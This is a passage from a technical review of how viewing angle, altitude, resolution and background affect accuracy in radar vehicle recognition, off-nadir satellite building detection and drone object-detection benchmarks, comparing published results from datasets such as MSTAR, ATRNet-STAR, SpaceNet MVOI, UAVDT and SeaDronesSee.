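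Larger changes of angle lower the score, but the public images allow only a narrow test. In the usual version, only three vehicles have test images at 30 and 45 degrees: the 2S1 howitzer, the BRDM-2 scout car and the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, Inkawhich (2025) of the US Air Force Research Laboratory compared a shift of 2 degrees with one of 13 degrees. With the larger shift, the score fell from 99.6 to 94.1 percent for a network pre-trained on radar images and from 99.3 to 84.8 percent for one pre-trained on photographs. Results from different studies are hard to combine because the tests have many versions. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones.

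MSTAR scores are also hard to interpret because the training and test images of a vehicle share the same ground clutter, so a network can learn the ground instead of the vehicle. Researchers had pointed this out by 2005. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated the check with a modern network by blanking out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every 128 × 128 image. This left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, yet the network still named the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. A score of 99 percent therefore does not show that a network has learned the vehicle's signature.

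### ATRNet-STAR

A team at China's National University of Defense Technology built *ATRNet-STAR* to replace MSTAR. A drone carried a radar with two antennas, one for X-band and one for the shorter-wavelength Ku-band, past 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle. The radar recorded all four polarizations at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, with a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 m. The vehicles stood in five settings: a city, a factory, sandstone, bare soil and woodland. The team placed each vehicle off-centre in its image by a random amount to stop networks from relying on a fixed position.

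The collection has 194,324 images, but this total counts each view twice, once in the radar's slant geometry and once projected onto the ground. Shaya counted 97,375 images in the ground version, which most of the tests use. Coverage also varies by location. The city images show the vehicles every 5 degrees of azimuth but only in X-band, while images from the other four places are 30 degrees apart. Woodland and bare soil have only 11 of the 40 vehicle types.

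The team split the same images into training and test sets in several ways. One split is random, so the training and test conditions match. In each of the others, the two sets differ in a single condition. The table gives the accuracy of three networks in percent, where guessing would score 2.5. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network and ViT is a transformer, both pre-trained on photographs. SARATR-X is a transformer-based network that had further pre-training on about 180,000 unlabeled radar images.

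| Training images | Test images | Number of training images | ViT | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70% | Remaining 30% | 68,091 | 76.4 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| X-band | Ku-band | 27,711 | 65.7 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| HH polarization | HV, VH and VV | 24,361 | 53.6 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Depression 15° | 30° | 24,361 | 43.7 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Depression 15° | 45° | 24,361 | 31.0 | 45.1 | 41.2 |
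| Depression 15° | 60° | 24,361 | 16.7 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Azimuth 0–60° | 60–360° | 18,636 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 26.4 |
| Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 19,584 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 19.5 |

Changes of angle lowered scores far more than changes of band or polarization. ConvNeXt kept 92 percent of its matched score when the band changed and 87 percent when the polarization changed. It kept only 45 percent across the three new depression angles together and 22 percent across the new azimuths. SARATR-X showed the same pattern, so pre-training on radar images did not solve the problem of angle. ViT had the highest score of the three models on new azimuths, and *ATRNet-STAR* describes it as insensitive to azimuth, but it still lost 47 points from a much lower matched score.

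The scattering model partly explains this. Changing the frequency alters the relative strengths of the scattering centres and how sharply each one responds to angle, but not their positions. Changing the azimuth replaces many of the centres, and changing the depression angle also shifts those that remain.

Vehicle symmetry probably affects the azimuth results. The untrained sectors from 60 to 120 degrees and from 300 to 360 degrees both border the training sector, but ConvNeXt scored 26.2 percent in the first and 36.6 percent in the second. The other two networks also did better in the second. If zero degrees is a view of the front or rear, then for a vehicle whose left and right sides match, the views from 300 to 360 degrees mirror those in the training sector. The test is especially severe because, outside the city, the training sector contains only about two azimuths per vehicle.

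The band and polarization tests, by contrast, are probably easier than a real change of radar. The drone's radar recorded all four polarizations together, so almost every HH training image has three matching images in the test set, showing the same vehicle on the same ground from the same angle. A different radar on another day would not produce such matches, and transfer between radars is a separate problem.

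Other kinds of recogniser gave the same ranking of conditions. *SAR-GTR* (2025), which combines extracted scattering centres with ordinary image features, scored 85.2 percent when the band changed, 73.3 when the polarization changed, 37.8 on new depression angles and 27.1 on new azimuths. Two networks in *ATRNet-STAR* used complex images, which keep the phase of the echo as well as its strength. They scored only 21.8 and 28.3 percent on new depression angles, probably because phase is even more sensitive to geometry. When SARATR-X both located and identified the vehicles, its AP50 fell from 95.5 under matched conditions to 55.4 at 30 degrees, 35.0 at 45 and 9.9 at 60.

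### Fewer training images or a different angle?

All the shifted settings have far fewer training images than the matched one, which could explain part of the loss. Comparing the polarization and depression settings helps check this, because both have 24,361 training images and the same number of test images. ConvNeXt scored 83.1 percent in the polarization setting and 43.1 percent in the depression setting. Even if the smaller training set caused the whole 13-point loss in the polarization setting, it would not explain the additional 40 points lost in the depression setting.

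*ATRNet-STAR* reports another matched test, which adds the ten MSTAR vehicles for a total of 50 types and has only 18,071 training images. ConvNeXt scored 81.6 percent, compared with 21.1 percent on new azimuths after training on slightly more images. A smaller training set clearly lowers accuracy, since 81.6 percent is well below 96.0 percent. This may explain much of the modest loss in the band and polarization settings, but it cannot explain most of the loss in the angle settings.

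Shaya removed the difference in size by giving each network 230 images of each vehicle type for training and validation, whatever the depression angles. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs for networks trained at a single angle. The figures in bold, where the training and test angles match, come from the validation images.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
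| 15° | **88.0** | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | **87.8** | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | **89.2** | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | **82.8** |

These results separate training mismatch from information loss. A network trained at 15 degrees scored 88.0 percent at that angle and 22.4 percent at 60 degrees, a loss of 65.6 points. A network trained on the same number of images from 60 degrees scored 82.8 percent at 60 degrees. Training mismatch therefore accounts for about 60 of the points lost, and information loss and other difficulties for about 5. Some information loss is expected because the steeper view nearly doubles the size of a resolution cell on the ground, measured across the flight path. The network trained and tested at 45 degrees scored slightly higher than the one trained and tested at 15 degrees, so nearly all of the loss at 45 degrees comes from mismatch. The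 bold figures are probably a little high because Shaya also used the validation images to decide which version of each network to keep.

Averaged over all combinations of training angles, accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Accuracy also differed widely between pairs of angles the same distance apart. Transfer between 30 and 45 degrees gave 71 to 72 percent in both directions, but transfer between 45 and 60 degrees gave only 42 to 50 percent. Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that shadow, layover and the dominant scattering centres all change fastest at steep angles. Layover does, but shadow length changes fastest at shallow angles, so layover and the changing set of scattering centres are the likelier causes of the poorer transfer between 45 and 60 degrees.

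Adding a second training angle did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. A network trained only on images taken at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent on images taken at 45 degrees. Dividing the training images between 30 and 60 degrees, on either side of the test angle, gave 71.3 percent. Dividing them between 15 and 30 degrees lowered the score to 63.9 percent, because the images taken at 15 degrees were too far from the test angle to be of much use. More angles might help in a larger collection, but Shaya did not test this.

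A gap in training angles reduces accuracy on the affected vehicles more when other vehicles do not share it. In another experiment, 30 of the 40 types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, and the other ten had them only at 15. Accuracy on those ten types at 60 degrees was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images at that angle. The network assigned 89.5 percent of their images to one of the other 30 types, compared with 75 percent expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned to associate the features of 60-degree images with the types it was trained on at that angle. Its accuracy on those 30 types was 68.6 percent, so an operator who checked only those would not notice the problem.

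### Background and unlabelled images

ATRNet-STAR varies the background more than MSTAR does, but its random split into training and test images still lets networks use the ground to identify vehicles. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles, ConvNeXt still classified 63.3 percent of them correctly under matched conditions. SARATR-X reached 67.5 percent, so pre-training on radar images had increased its use of the background.

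This background clue lowers accuracy when the scene changes. Shaya's ConvNeXt, trained on sandstone and bare soil, scored 22.8 percent in the city, factory and woodland with whole images, and 30.8 percent when training and testing used only a square around the vehicle. The background therefore caused part of the loss, but most of the loss remained without it. The depression-angle experiments used whole images, and the ground's appearance also changes with angle, so unfamiliar ground may have caused some of the loss there. No one has yet repeated those experiments with the background removed.

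Training on unlabelled images from the new angles improves accuracy considerably. Inkawhich took DINOv2, a general-purpose network pre-trained on photographs, and trained it further on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images. A second version was also trained on 68,091 unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images, which covered every angle. Both versions were then trained to recognise the vehicle types from the same labelled images. In the depression test, where the labelled images were all taken at 15 degrees, the second version was 63.8 percent accurate at the other angles, compared with 44.1 percent for the first. In the azimuth test, the second version reached 66.0 percent and the first 36.6 percent. This is further evidence of training mismatch, since unlabelled images could not have helped if the test images lacked the necessary detail.

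Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the highest scores so far in *XuanJian-DINOSAR*. Their network reached 98.4 percent after the change of band, 96.6 after the change of polarization, 77.2 on new azimuths and 71.3 on new depression angles, though only 59.6 at a depression angle of 60 degrees. They pre-trained it on the same 68,091 ATRNet-STAR images, many of which are also in the test sets of the shifted settings because every setting divides the same collection. Inkawhich acknowledges this overlap for his own network and argues that it is legitimate when a user can collect unlabelled images before having to identify anything. The scores apply to that situation, and a network should do worse at an angle that was missing from its pre-training images.

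### Aircraft seen from satellites

All of ATRNet-STAR's vehicles are civilian. One airborne radar system made all the public images, so they cannot be used to measure how much accuracy would fall with a change of resolution or platform. The team also took some satellite images of the same vehicles and scenes but has not yet released them.

In a German Aerospace Center study, Pulella and colleagues tested aircraft recognition on satellite radar images taken under conditions absent from training, though again with essentially one radar design. They used 60 images of five airports, taken between 2015 and 2019 by the twin satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X and containing 1,614 aircraft of four types. Each test kept one condition out of training: incidence angles of 40 to 45 degrees, winter, or one of the airports. The table gives recall for the most common aircraft type, first with the images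 divided at random and then with the condition held out.

| Condition held out | Small network | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence angles of 40–45° | 100% → 45% | 99% → 66% |
| Winter | 100% → 51% | 99% → 53% |
| One airport | 97% → 72% | 98% → 85% |

The test at the unseen incidence angle had 334 training aircraft of this type, compared with 275 in the random division, so the loss did not come from a shortage of training examples. The training images included angles on both sides of the missing one, at about 31 and 52 degrees, but as in Shaya's experiments, these images were a poor substitute for images at the missing angle.

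The test sets are too small for fine comparisons because the angle and winter tests include only a few dozen aircraft of this type. When InceptionV3 had to distinguish all four types, its average accuracy per class was 95 percent at the unseen angle and 82 percent with the random division. One type had only one aircraft in that test set and another had only three, so a single aircraft could change the average by many points.

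Pulella and colleagues conclude that acquisition geometry matters most for generalisation. Their recall figures support this for the small network, but InceptionV3 lost more recall in winter than at the unseen angle. Snow around a parked aircraft can appear as bright in the radar image as the fuselage and tail, which makes the aircraft hard to separate from the ground. The winter test also had fewer training aircraft (222 compared with 275), which may have added to the loss.

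## Satellite images of the same ground from different angles

A camera satellite can turn as it passes over a city and photograph all of it from many angles, much as radar teams image parked vehicles. Researchers have used the satellite images mainly to find buildings and roads, so the images provide mostly indirect evidence about vehicles, aircraft and ships.

Satellites often photograph the ground at an angle because they are seldom directly overhead. Maxar, a satellite operator, explains in *A unique perspective* that accepting a wider range of angles gives more chances to photograph a place but lowers the resolution. After a disaster, getting an image quickly matters more than getting a sharp one. Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *SpaceNet MVOI*, give the example of San Juan, Puerto Rico, after Hurricane Maria, where the first public high-resolution, cloud-free image was taken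 at an off-nadir angle of 51.9 degrees.

### What an oblique view changes

Tilting a satellite's camera stretches its pixels even more than the flat-ground formula predicts, because the Earth's curvature makes the line of sight meet the ground at a larger angle from the vertical than the off-nadir angle. For WorldView-2, a commercial satellite about 770 km up, the geometry gives:

| Off-nadir angle | Angle from the vertical at the ground | Shift of a roof 10 m high | Air path compared with a vertical view |
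|---|---|---|---|
| 25° | 28° | 5.4 m | 1.1 times |
| 40° | 46° | 10.4 m | 1.4 times |
| 54° | 65° | 21.5 m | 2.4 times |

The imagery vendor Geopera uses a simpler rule that treats the Earth as flat. At 25 degrees, the rule gives nearly the same air path and a shift of 4.7 m, but it would be badly wrong at 54 degrees.

When a satellite views the ground at an angle, buildings appear to lean away from it, so the roof no longer covers the footprint, the building's outline on the ground. The wall facing the satellite becomes visible, and the building hides the ground behind it. When the satellite looks 54 degrees away from straight down, a building 10 m high hides a strip 21.5 m wide. The lean is already visible at 10 and 18 degrees in the examples from *S2Looking* (2021), a collection of side-looking satellite images for detecting changes to buildings. An angled view also adds haze because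 the light passes through more air.

Lighting in an image depends on the direction the camera faces as well as its viewing angle. North of the tropics, a camera facing north captures the sunlit southern walls of buildings, while one facing south, towards the sun, captures walls in shade.

### 27 looks at Atlanta

SpaceNet MVOI (Multi-View Overhead Imagery) contains 27 images of the same 665 square kilometres in and around Atlanta, Georgia. WorldView-2 took them within five minutes on 22 December 2009. Their angles range from 32.5 degrees off-nadir facing south (written as −32.5) to 54 degrees facing north, and the closest to vertical is 7.8 degrees. Expert labellers outlined 126,747 building footprints on the 7.8-degree image, and the dataset uses the same outlines for all 27.

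Weir and colleagues trained each model on 80 percent of the locations and tested it on the other 20 percent, keeping all images of a location in the same set. They scored the models by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A prediction counted as correct if its overlap with the labelled footprint met a threshold of 0.5. The table gives F1 for models trained on images from every angle.

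| Model | Up to 25° | 25–40° | 40° and over | Retention, steepest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TernausNet | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 35% |
| YOLT | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 41% |
| Mask R-CNN (outlines) | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 15% |
| Mask R-CNN (boxes) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 18% |
| U-Net | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 21% |

All the models had seen steep views in training, so unfamiliar angles cannot explain these losses. The single pass also rules out many other causes, because the buildings, season, sun's position and camera hardly changed in five minutes. But as the angle grew, the GSD rose from 0.46 to 1.67 m together with a lengthening air path, and buildings leaned further and hid more of their surroundings.

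Look direction also varies with angle. All nine looks at 40 degrees or more face north, while the eight that face south reach only 32.5 degrees. Models did worse on south-facing looks than on north-facing ones at similar angles. The looks at 40 degrees or more had the lowest scores even though they had the better light, so a south-facing look at 50 degrees might be harder still. The difference between north and south may be smaller in summer, because the late December sun over Atlanta rises only about 33 degrees above the horizon and shadows were unusually long.

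To isolate the effect of resolution, Weir and colleagues degraded every image to 1.67 m, the GSD of the most oblique view, and retrained TernausNet. Its score near nadir fell only from 0.62 to 0.59, and its score at 40 degrees and over stayed at 0.22. Coarser sampling therefore explains little of the drop from 0.62 to 0.22 between these angles. However, degrading a near-vertical image does not reproduce the extra haze or the pixels stretched in one direction that also make oblique images less clear.

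F1 also fell more in residential areas than in urban or industrial ones. Between the group nearest nadir and the steepest group, it fell by 0.41 in dense residential areas, 0.37 in sparse residential areas, 0.30 in urban areas and 0.28 in industrial areas.

### Training at some angles or all of them

Weir and colleagues also trained TernausNet on each group of angles separately.

| Training angles | Tested up to 25° | Tested at 25–40° | Tested at 40° and over |
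|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 25–40° | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 40° and over | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| All | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The score of the model trained near nadir fell by 0.55 when it was tested at the steepest viewing angles. A model trained at those angles scored 0.27 there, which was 0.23 higher, so training mismatch accounts for a little over two-fifths of the loss. The other 0.32 comes from information loss and from the greater difficulty of placing a footprint under a leaning building. In Shaya's radar experiments, by contrast, mismatch caused nearly all the loss when the depression angle changed.

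The model trained at 40 degrees and over also did poorly near nadir, scoring only 0.13, even though the images there are sharper and the buildings hide less. It had probably learned to correct for the lean of the buildings. The images at those steep angles all face almost the same way, so the buildings lean in one direction, and a model can learn to shift its outlines in a way that is wrong for a vertical view.

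A model trained on all angles scored best or nearly best up to 40 degrees, but 0.05 lower than a specialised model at the steepest angles. It did not transfer to a new city, scoring 0.68 on the 7.8-degree view of Atlanta but 0.01 on earlier SpaceNet images of Las Vegas. A model trained on Las Vegas scored 0.62 there and 0.00 in Atlanta. The Las Vegas images also had a finer resolution, about 0.3 m, so the test changed both city and resolution.

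Weir and colleagues compared models using a generalisation score, which divides a model's F1 on unfamiliar angles by the F1 of the same architecture trained on those angles. Mask R-CNN averaged 0.78 and TernausNet 0.42, although TernausNet had the higher F1 in every group when both were trained on all angles. A weak model can therefore have a high generalisation score, just as it can have high retention.

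*Road Network and Travel Time Extraction from Multiple Look Angles* (Van Etten, Shermeyer and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison for roads on the same 27 looks. Its score measures how closely travel times through the extracted road network match those through the real one (1 is a perfect match). A model trained only on the look closest to vertical peaked at 0.57 and held up reasonably well to about 25 degrees, then dropped sharply. The model trained on all angles stayed above 0.5 from 32 degrees facing south to 36 degrees facing north, and fell to about 0.2 at 53 degrees. It matched each specialised model on that model's own angles, within the margin of error, so for roads, training on all angles added robustness without a measurable loss of accuracy.

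Scores for roads fell by 65 percent between nadir and 53 degrees, while published scores for buildings fell by 91 percent. Van Etten and colleagues suggest that roads are easier because they connect, so the visible stretches help a model fill in the hidden ones. Roads also have no height, so a road label drawn on a vertical image stays in the right place on an oblique one, while a label for a house's roof does not.

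### The SpaceNet 4 competition

In the SpaceNet 4 competition, held in October 2018, entrants had to find buildings in the Atlanta images. *Automated Feature Extraction Using High Off-Nadir Satellite Imagery* (Bacastow, Van Etten and Weir, 2019) presents the results. *The Challenge Defined*, a summary by the competition's host, Topcoder, compares the five best entries. For more than 80 percent of the buildings, either all five entries found the building or all five missed it, although they used different networks. This agreement suggests that the shared images and labels limited the results more than the choice of network did. The entries disagreed most at the steepest angles.

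The best entry found 90 percent of buildings larger than 105 square metres but only 20 percent of those smaller than 40. Even in images taken from closest to vertical, the winner's recall kept improving with building size up to about 120 square metres, according to In-Q-Tel, whose laboratory helped to run the competition. Buildings partly covered by trees were only slightly less likely to be found.

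### Missed buildings and misplaced footprints

Part of the measured loss comes from how a correct answer is defined. For example, a model might perfectly outline the roof of a house 12 m wide and 5 m high, about the size of many buildings in the Atlanta set, but make no correction for lean. If the roof shifts by d metres along the width, its overlap with the footprint is (12 − d)/(12 + d). The model has found the house at both 25 and 40 degrees off-nadir, but the overlap of 0.63 at 25 degrees counts as a hit and the overlap of 0.40 at 40 degrees counts as a miss.

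Hao, Baireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Building Segmentation for Off-Nadir Satellite Imagery*, dealt with this by redrawing the test labels by hand for every view above 40 degrees. Their basic network had an F1 of 0.78 up to 25 degrees and 0.63 at 40 degrees and over, keeping 82 percent of its score. The new labels do not explain all of the difference from TernausNet's 35 percent, because Hao and colleagues also scored individual pixels, which is more lenient than scoring whole buildings.

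Newer collections label roofs and footprints separately. *DragOSM* (2025) introduced ReBO, a set of images from 41 cities in 22 countries, and reported test results separately for near-nadir and off-nadir images. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Model | Roofs, near-nadir | Roofs, off-nadir | Footprints, near-nadir | Footprints, off-nadir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 78.8 |
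| PolyFootNet | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.3 | 80.3 |
| OBM | 89.4 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 78.6 |

The models found roofs almost equally well in both kinds of image and lost accuracy mainly on footprints. The comparison is less controlled than MVOI's because the two groups of images show different buildings, and OBM and PolyFootNet were given a box around each roof as a hint. Still, it suggests that much of the difficulty at moderate angles comes from locating where a visible building meets the ground.

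*ObliCity* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats predicting the offset from a building's roof to its footprint as a separate task, in which the model is given the roof outline. The test set has 30,109 buildings in satellite and drone images. The best model's average error was 8 pixels overall but 89 pixels for offsets of 100 pixels or more. The paper also shows that overlap scores can stay high despite offset errors when the roof is large and the offset small. *LoDEOT* (2026) reports a footprint AP50 of 54.6 percent on BONAI, a set of satellite images of Chinese cities, for a model that must also find the roof.

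These benchmarks cover many more cities than MVOI, but they do not show one place from many closely spaced angles, as MVOI does. OmniCity, another building dataset, has five views of the same areas, but studies of footprints commonly use only one.

### The look angle as an input

A satellite operator knows the off-nadir angle of every image, so a model can receive it along with the pixels. Hao and colleagues passed the angle and the GSD through a small network and joined the result to the image features. F1 rose from 0.775 to 0.782 at angles up to 25 degrees, and from 0.635 to 0.642 at 40 degrees and over. A more elaborate method gave the same gain at the steepest angles and less elsewhere. The gains are probably small because the angle can already be inferred from visible walls and the direction in which buildings lean. DrivenData's *Overhead Geopose Challenge* competition relied on the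 same clues, since models had to estimate the height of objects and the direction of gravity from a single oblique image.

Large pretrained models offer another way to use this information. *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) describes a general method, in which the metadata c rescale and shift the image features F:

FiLM(F | c) = γ(c) ⊙ F + β(c).

The functions γ and β are learned, and ⊙ denotes element-wise multiplication. It lists viewing angle among the metadata, but prominent models use other kinds. *Towards a Unified Copernicus Foundation Model for Earth Vision* (2025) encodes location, area and time, and found location the most useful. *GeoCore-9B* (2026), which generates satellite images, uses GSD, latitude and longitude. No one seems to have published a test of a large pretrained model on MVOI's angle groups, so it is unknown whether larger and more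 varied training sets have narrowed the gap.

Giving a model the viewing angle can also mislead it. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) studied radar range profiles, which record echo strength against distance. Knowing the aspect angle improved recognition, even when the angle was estimated. But in one set of ships the improvement was suspiciously large, perhaps because the radar had recorded different ships at different angles, so the model could identify a ship from its angle.

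### Vehicles, aircraft and ships

The results for buildings probably overstate how much lean would reduce accuracy on military targets. Labels for vehicles usually outline the visible object, so a model does not have to infer a hidden footprint, and lean affects it much less.

Resolution should matter more for vehicles than for buildings. A vehicle 7 m by 3 m covers 21 square metres, and the best SpaceNet 4 entry missed four in five buildings smaller than about twice that area. The vehicle spans about 15 by 7 pixels at a GSD of 0.46 m but only 4 by 2 at 1.67 m. MVOI's finding that resolution hardly matters may therefore not hold for vehicles. Weir and colleagues note that their finding conflicts with earlier work, in which detectors found small cars better in artificially sharpened images. Large ships and airliners span more pixels, but telling one type from another may depend on details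 as small as a car.

Hidden ground is also a greater problem for vehicles than for buildings. At 54 degrees, a building 10 m high hides a strip of ground wide enough for a column of parked lorries. Tall objects rarely hide ships at sea or aircraft on open aprons.

Direct evidence is scarce because xView and DOTA, two large datasets that label all three kinds of target, consist of near-vertical images, according to a survey by Weir and colleagues. *Vehicle detection and counting from VHR satellite images* (2019) reported good results but called for accuracy figures specific to the conditions of each image. The satellite proposed in *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) avoids the problem by pointing straight down whenever it takes a picture. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) found that drone detectors also do better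 looking straight down than at an oblique angle, though drone images have much finer resolution than satellite images. The Atlanta images could be used to test the effect directly on parked vehicles, but their public labels cover only buildings and roads.

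## Drone images sorted by altitude and camera angle

Drone footage supplies some of the evidence on vehicles and people that satellite collections lack. A drone often flies low enough to put dozens of pixels on a car, and it can log its altitude and camera angle. Researchers usually film first, then train a detector on images from across the collection, divide the test images by altitude or angle, and score each group separately. This is much cheaper than parking known vehicles and flying planned passes over them. However, the groups may also differ in location, camera, lighting, object types and how much of the training set resembles them.

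### UAVDT

*The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark* (Du, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced UAVDT, a set of 100 videos of city traffic with about 80,000 labelled frames. It sorts the videos by altitude into low (10 to 30 m), medium (30 to 70 m) and high (above 70 m), and by camera angle into front, side and bird's-eye views. The frames measure only 1080 × 540 pixels, and the smallest vehicles cover 0.005 percent of a frame, about 29 pixels. The training and test videos come from different places. Detection is tested on only 20 videos, so the score for any one condition depends on a few flights.

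*Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wu, Suresh and colleagues, 2019), a study partly from the US Army Research Laboratory, used these labels to make a detector less sensitive to flight conditions. Its method, called nuisance disentanglement, aims to make the detector's internal features describe vehicles without revealing altitude, viewing angle or light.

The network has three parts. The first, f_T, turns an image X into features. The second, f_O, finds vehicles in those features. The third is a set of classifiers, f_N, each of which tries to work out one flight condition from the same features. Training alternates between two steps:

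1. Adjust f_T and f_O to minimise L_O + Σ γᵢ L_ne,i.
2. Adjust the classifiers to minimise their own error in naming the conditions.

L_O is the detection error. L_ne,i is the negative entropy of classifier i's output, which is lowest when the classifier gives every condition the same probability. The weight γᵢ sets how strongly training removes clues to condition i. A poor classifier would also give uncertain answers, even if the features contained many clues, so Wu and colleagues retrained the classifiers whenever any classifier's accuracy fell to 90 percent or below, and reset them every 1,000 iterations.

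The table gives AP at an overlap threshold of 0.7 for the ordinary detector, one trained to remove only altitude clues, and one trained to remove all three kinds of clue.

| Test images | Ordinary detector | Altitude removed | Altitude, angle and light removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low altitude | 68.1 | 66.4 | 74.8 |
| Medium altitude | 49.7 | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| High altitude | 18.7 | 15.7 | 20.6 |
| Front view | 53.3 | 53.9 | 64.9 |
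| Side view | 68.0 | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| Bird's-eye view | 27.1 | 24.6 | 28.8 |
| Day | 45.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| Night | 52.1 | 45.8 | 64.2 |
| All | 45.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |

Removing all three kinds of clue raised the overall score by 2.3 points, with the largest gains at night and in front views. The score at high altitude, the hardest condition, rose by less than 2 points. Removing only the altitude clues lowered high-altitude AP to between 14.6 and 16.7 at all four values of the weight γ that Wu and colleagues tried. Only one of those values raised the overall score, by 0.3 points.

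They do not explain the fall. One plausible reason is that altitude is useful evidence as well as a nuisance, because it determines how large a vehicle should appear. If the features contain no information about altitude, the detector has less evidence about whether a blob five pixels wide is a car.

The method did better on VisDrone, a larger and more varied collection of drone images, where it raised the average AP over ten object types from 48.4 to 52.8. That gain is probably a little high, because it comes from the best of six weights compared on the same images. Wu and colleagues also tested transfer by training two feature extractors on UAVDT, freezing them, and retraining only the final layers on VisDrone. The ordinary features gave an AP of 75.3 for vehicles and the disentangled features 79.5, above the 76.8 of a detector trained entirely on VisDrone.

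### How often harder conditions lower accuracy

*The Gap Is in the Geometry* (Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues, October 2026) is a meta-analysis of results from 67 papers on aerial and satellite imagery. It includes 19 comparisons in which a single paper tested the same methods under an easier and a harder condition. Accuracy fell under the harder condition in 315 of the 318 evaluations. The conditions include object size, frame rate and video length as well as altitude and angle.

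The figure of 315 out of 318 somewhat overstates how consistently accuracy fell, because it leaves out two comparisons in which the typical method improved. With those included, accuracy fell in about 95 percent of 333 evaluations. Angelidis and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers write benchmark papers to expose weaknesses, so hard conditions may be over-represented.

On UAVDT, the median retention is 0.27 from low to high altitude and 0.37 from side view to bird's-eye view. Both medians come from nine configurations in Wu and colleagues' paper, all variants of one detector tested on the same 20 videos. The agreement among the nine is therefore weak evidence about other detectors or places.

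Altitude also affects re-identification, the task of matching a target in one image to the same target in another. Median retention between 15 and 120 m was 0.65. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) reports a much larger drop when matching drone views to ground views, with the correct match ranked first in 36.0 percent of searches at 10 m and 15.9 percent at 15 m. Going from 10 to 15 m enlarges the GSD by only 50 percent, so the steeper viewing angle or differences between the two sets of images probably contributed. Matching drone images to satellite images worked better from the higher altitude. Recall at 150 m was 0.76 times recall at 300 m, presumably because the view from higher up looks more like the satellite's.

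The UAVDT figures also depend on the training set. *Diminishing Domain Bias by Leveraging Domain Labels in Object Detection on UAVs* (Kiefer, Messmer and Zell, 2021) counts the set's labelled objects by flight condition. High-altitude images make up about 1 percent of the training data, and none of them is a bird's-eye view. The retention of 0.27 therefore reflects both information loss and training mismatch. Retraining can't separate the two effects because UAVDT has too few labelled high-altitude images.

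### Why the highest images in SeaDronesSee are the easiest

*SeaDronesSee* (Varga, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021) contains footage of swimmers and boats in open water, filmed from 5 to 260 m. All six detectors tested had a higher AP50 in the highest altitude band than in the lowest, with a median retention of 1.41. The table shows the most accurate detector and a small one that can run on board a drone.

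| Altitude | Faster R-CNN (ResNeXt-101) | EfficientDet-D0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–56 m | 56.8 | 39.6 |
| 55–106 m | 54.6 | 38.0 |
| 106–157 m | 49.2 | 30.4 |
| 157–208 m | 65.0 | 42.5 |
| 208–259 m | 78.3 | 54.5 |

The higher score at 250 m is a result of confounding and does not mean that swimmers are easier to see from that height. Angelidis and colleagues note that the altitude groups also differ in viewing angle and in the mix of object classes, both of which affect the score.

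Varga and colleagues explain that the high-altitude images were mostly taken with the camera pointing straight down, because a shallow angle from that height would leave too few pixels on distant targets. The steep angle alone probably does not explain the high scores, because when they sorted the same test images by angle, the most accurate detector scored 51.5 on the steepest group and 68.3 on the shallowest.

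The mix of classes in a group of images could have a very large effect on its AP50, which is averaged here over six classes of very different difficulty. The most accurate detector scored 96.7 on boats, 82.4 on swimmers with life jackets and 78.1 on swimmers without them, but only 44.3 on people wearing life jackets aboard boats, 25.9 on people aboard boats without them, and 0.6 on loose life jackets. Its average over all six classes is 54.7, but the same detector would average 85.7 on a group of images containing only boats and swimmers.

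The aircraft and camera also vary with altitude. Ahmed and Pizarro (2025) report in *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* that the quadcopter images in a later version of the dataset stop at about 140 m, and that images from above 200 m come from a fixed-wing drone with other cameras. The division into training and test sets may also affect the results. Varga and colleagues cut each video into continuous stretches but divided still photographs at random. The fixed-wing drone's cameras took only stills, so neighbouring photographs of the same boat could end up in both sets.

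Confounding can exaggerate or hide the effect of altitude. UAVDT has few high-altitude training images, so altitude looks more harmful than it would be for a well-trained detector. In SeaDronesSee, other differences between the images hide any harm altitude does.

### Altitude and angle together in CODrone

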